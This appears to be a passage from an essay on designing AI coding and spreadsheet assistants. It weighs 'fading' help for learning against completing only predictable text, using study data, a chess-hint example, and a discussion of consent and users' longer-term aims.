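| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 44 characters | 82 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

So an assistant can do less and still be more popular, at least with a small group doing short tasks. But people rejected more than 90% of the suggestions from both assistants. The version they used also had a much looser threshold, about 0.06. With that setting, the assistant in the example would have written the fourth piece too, so it could still make some of the programmer's choices for her.

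Empower largely avoids the problem of consent because it doesn't withhold anything for the user's own good. But the study doesn't show whether it makes people more or less able to program alone, because participants worked without help only at the start, before using either assistant.

It may also not teach them much, because the text a language model can easily predict may be exactly what the user doesn't understand. Once the office worker had typed the start of her lookup formula, such an assistant would probably fill in $F$2:$G$50, because most people fix the range in formulas like this. It might leave her to choose which column to return. She would keep control of the report but still not know what the dollar signs do.

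The method can also make the opposite mistake. A variable's name is hard to predict but usually makes no difference to how a program works, so the assistant would stop there and leave the programmer with a decision that hardly matters.

### The case for fading anyway

Supporters of fading can reply that people's choices in the moment may defeat their longer-term aims. The chess students kept pressing the help button even though they knew it wouldn't help them win later games. So an assistant that grants every request doesn't always give people what they want overall. It isn't neutral either, because always answering also affects what people can do a year later.

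This reply works best when the user has stated her longer-term aim. If a worker said in January that she wanted to learn, an assistant that gives her a hint in February is following her own instruction, even if she would now prefer the formula. The reply is much weaker if the developer has only guessed at her aim. People do regret some of their choices, but a developer can't tell from that which choices this user will regret.

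She can also learn some skills and leave other tasks to the assistant. Yan and Gašević (2026), in *Agentivism*, propose a theory of learning in which people hand some tasks to AI, check the results, and turn what they want to keep into skills of their own. They would judge success by what someone can later do with less support. On this view, the worker could leave her charts to the assistant for good and still learn to fix her lookup formulas.

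An assistant could do this by giving her the formula the first time and offering to teach her if the fault comes back. If she accepts, she could agree to get hints on lookup formulas, with a finished answer available whenever a report is urgent. In Maier and colleagues' trial, messages about how people were using the assistant reduced requests for full answers without blocking any.

The exception for urgent reports would weaken the fading, since she might say every Monday's report is urgent. After several weeks of this, the assistant could ask whether she still wants to learn. If she says no, it should go back to fixing the formula.
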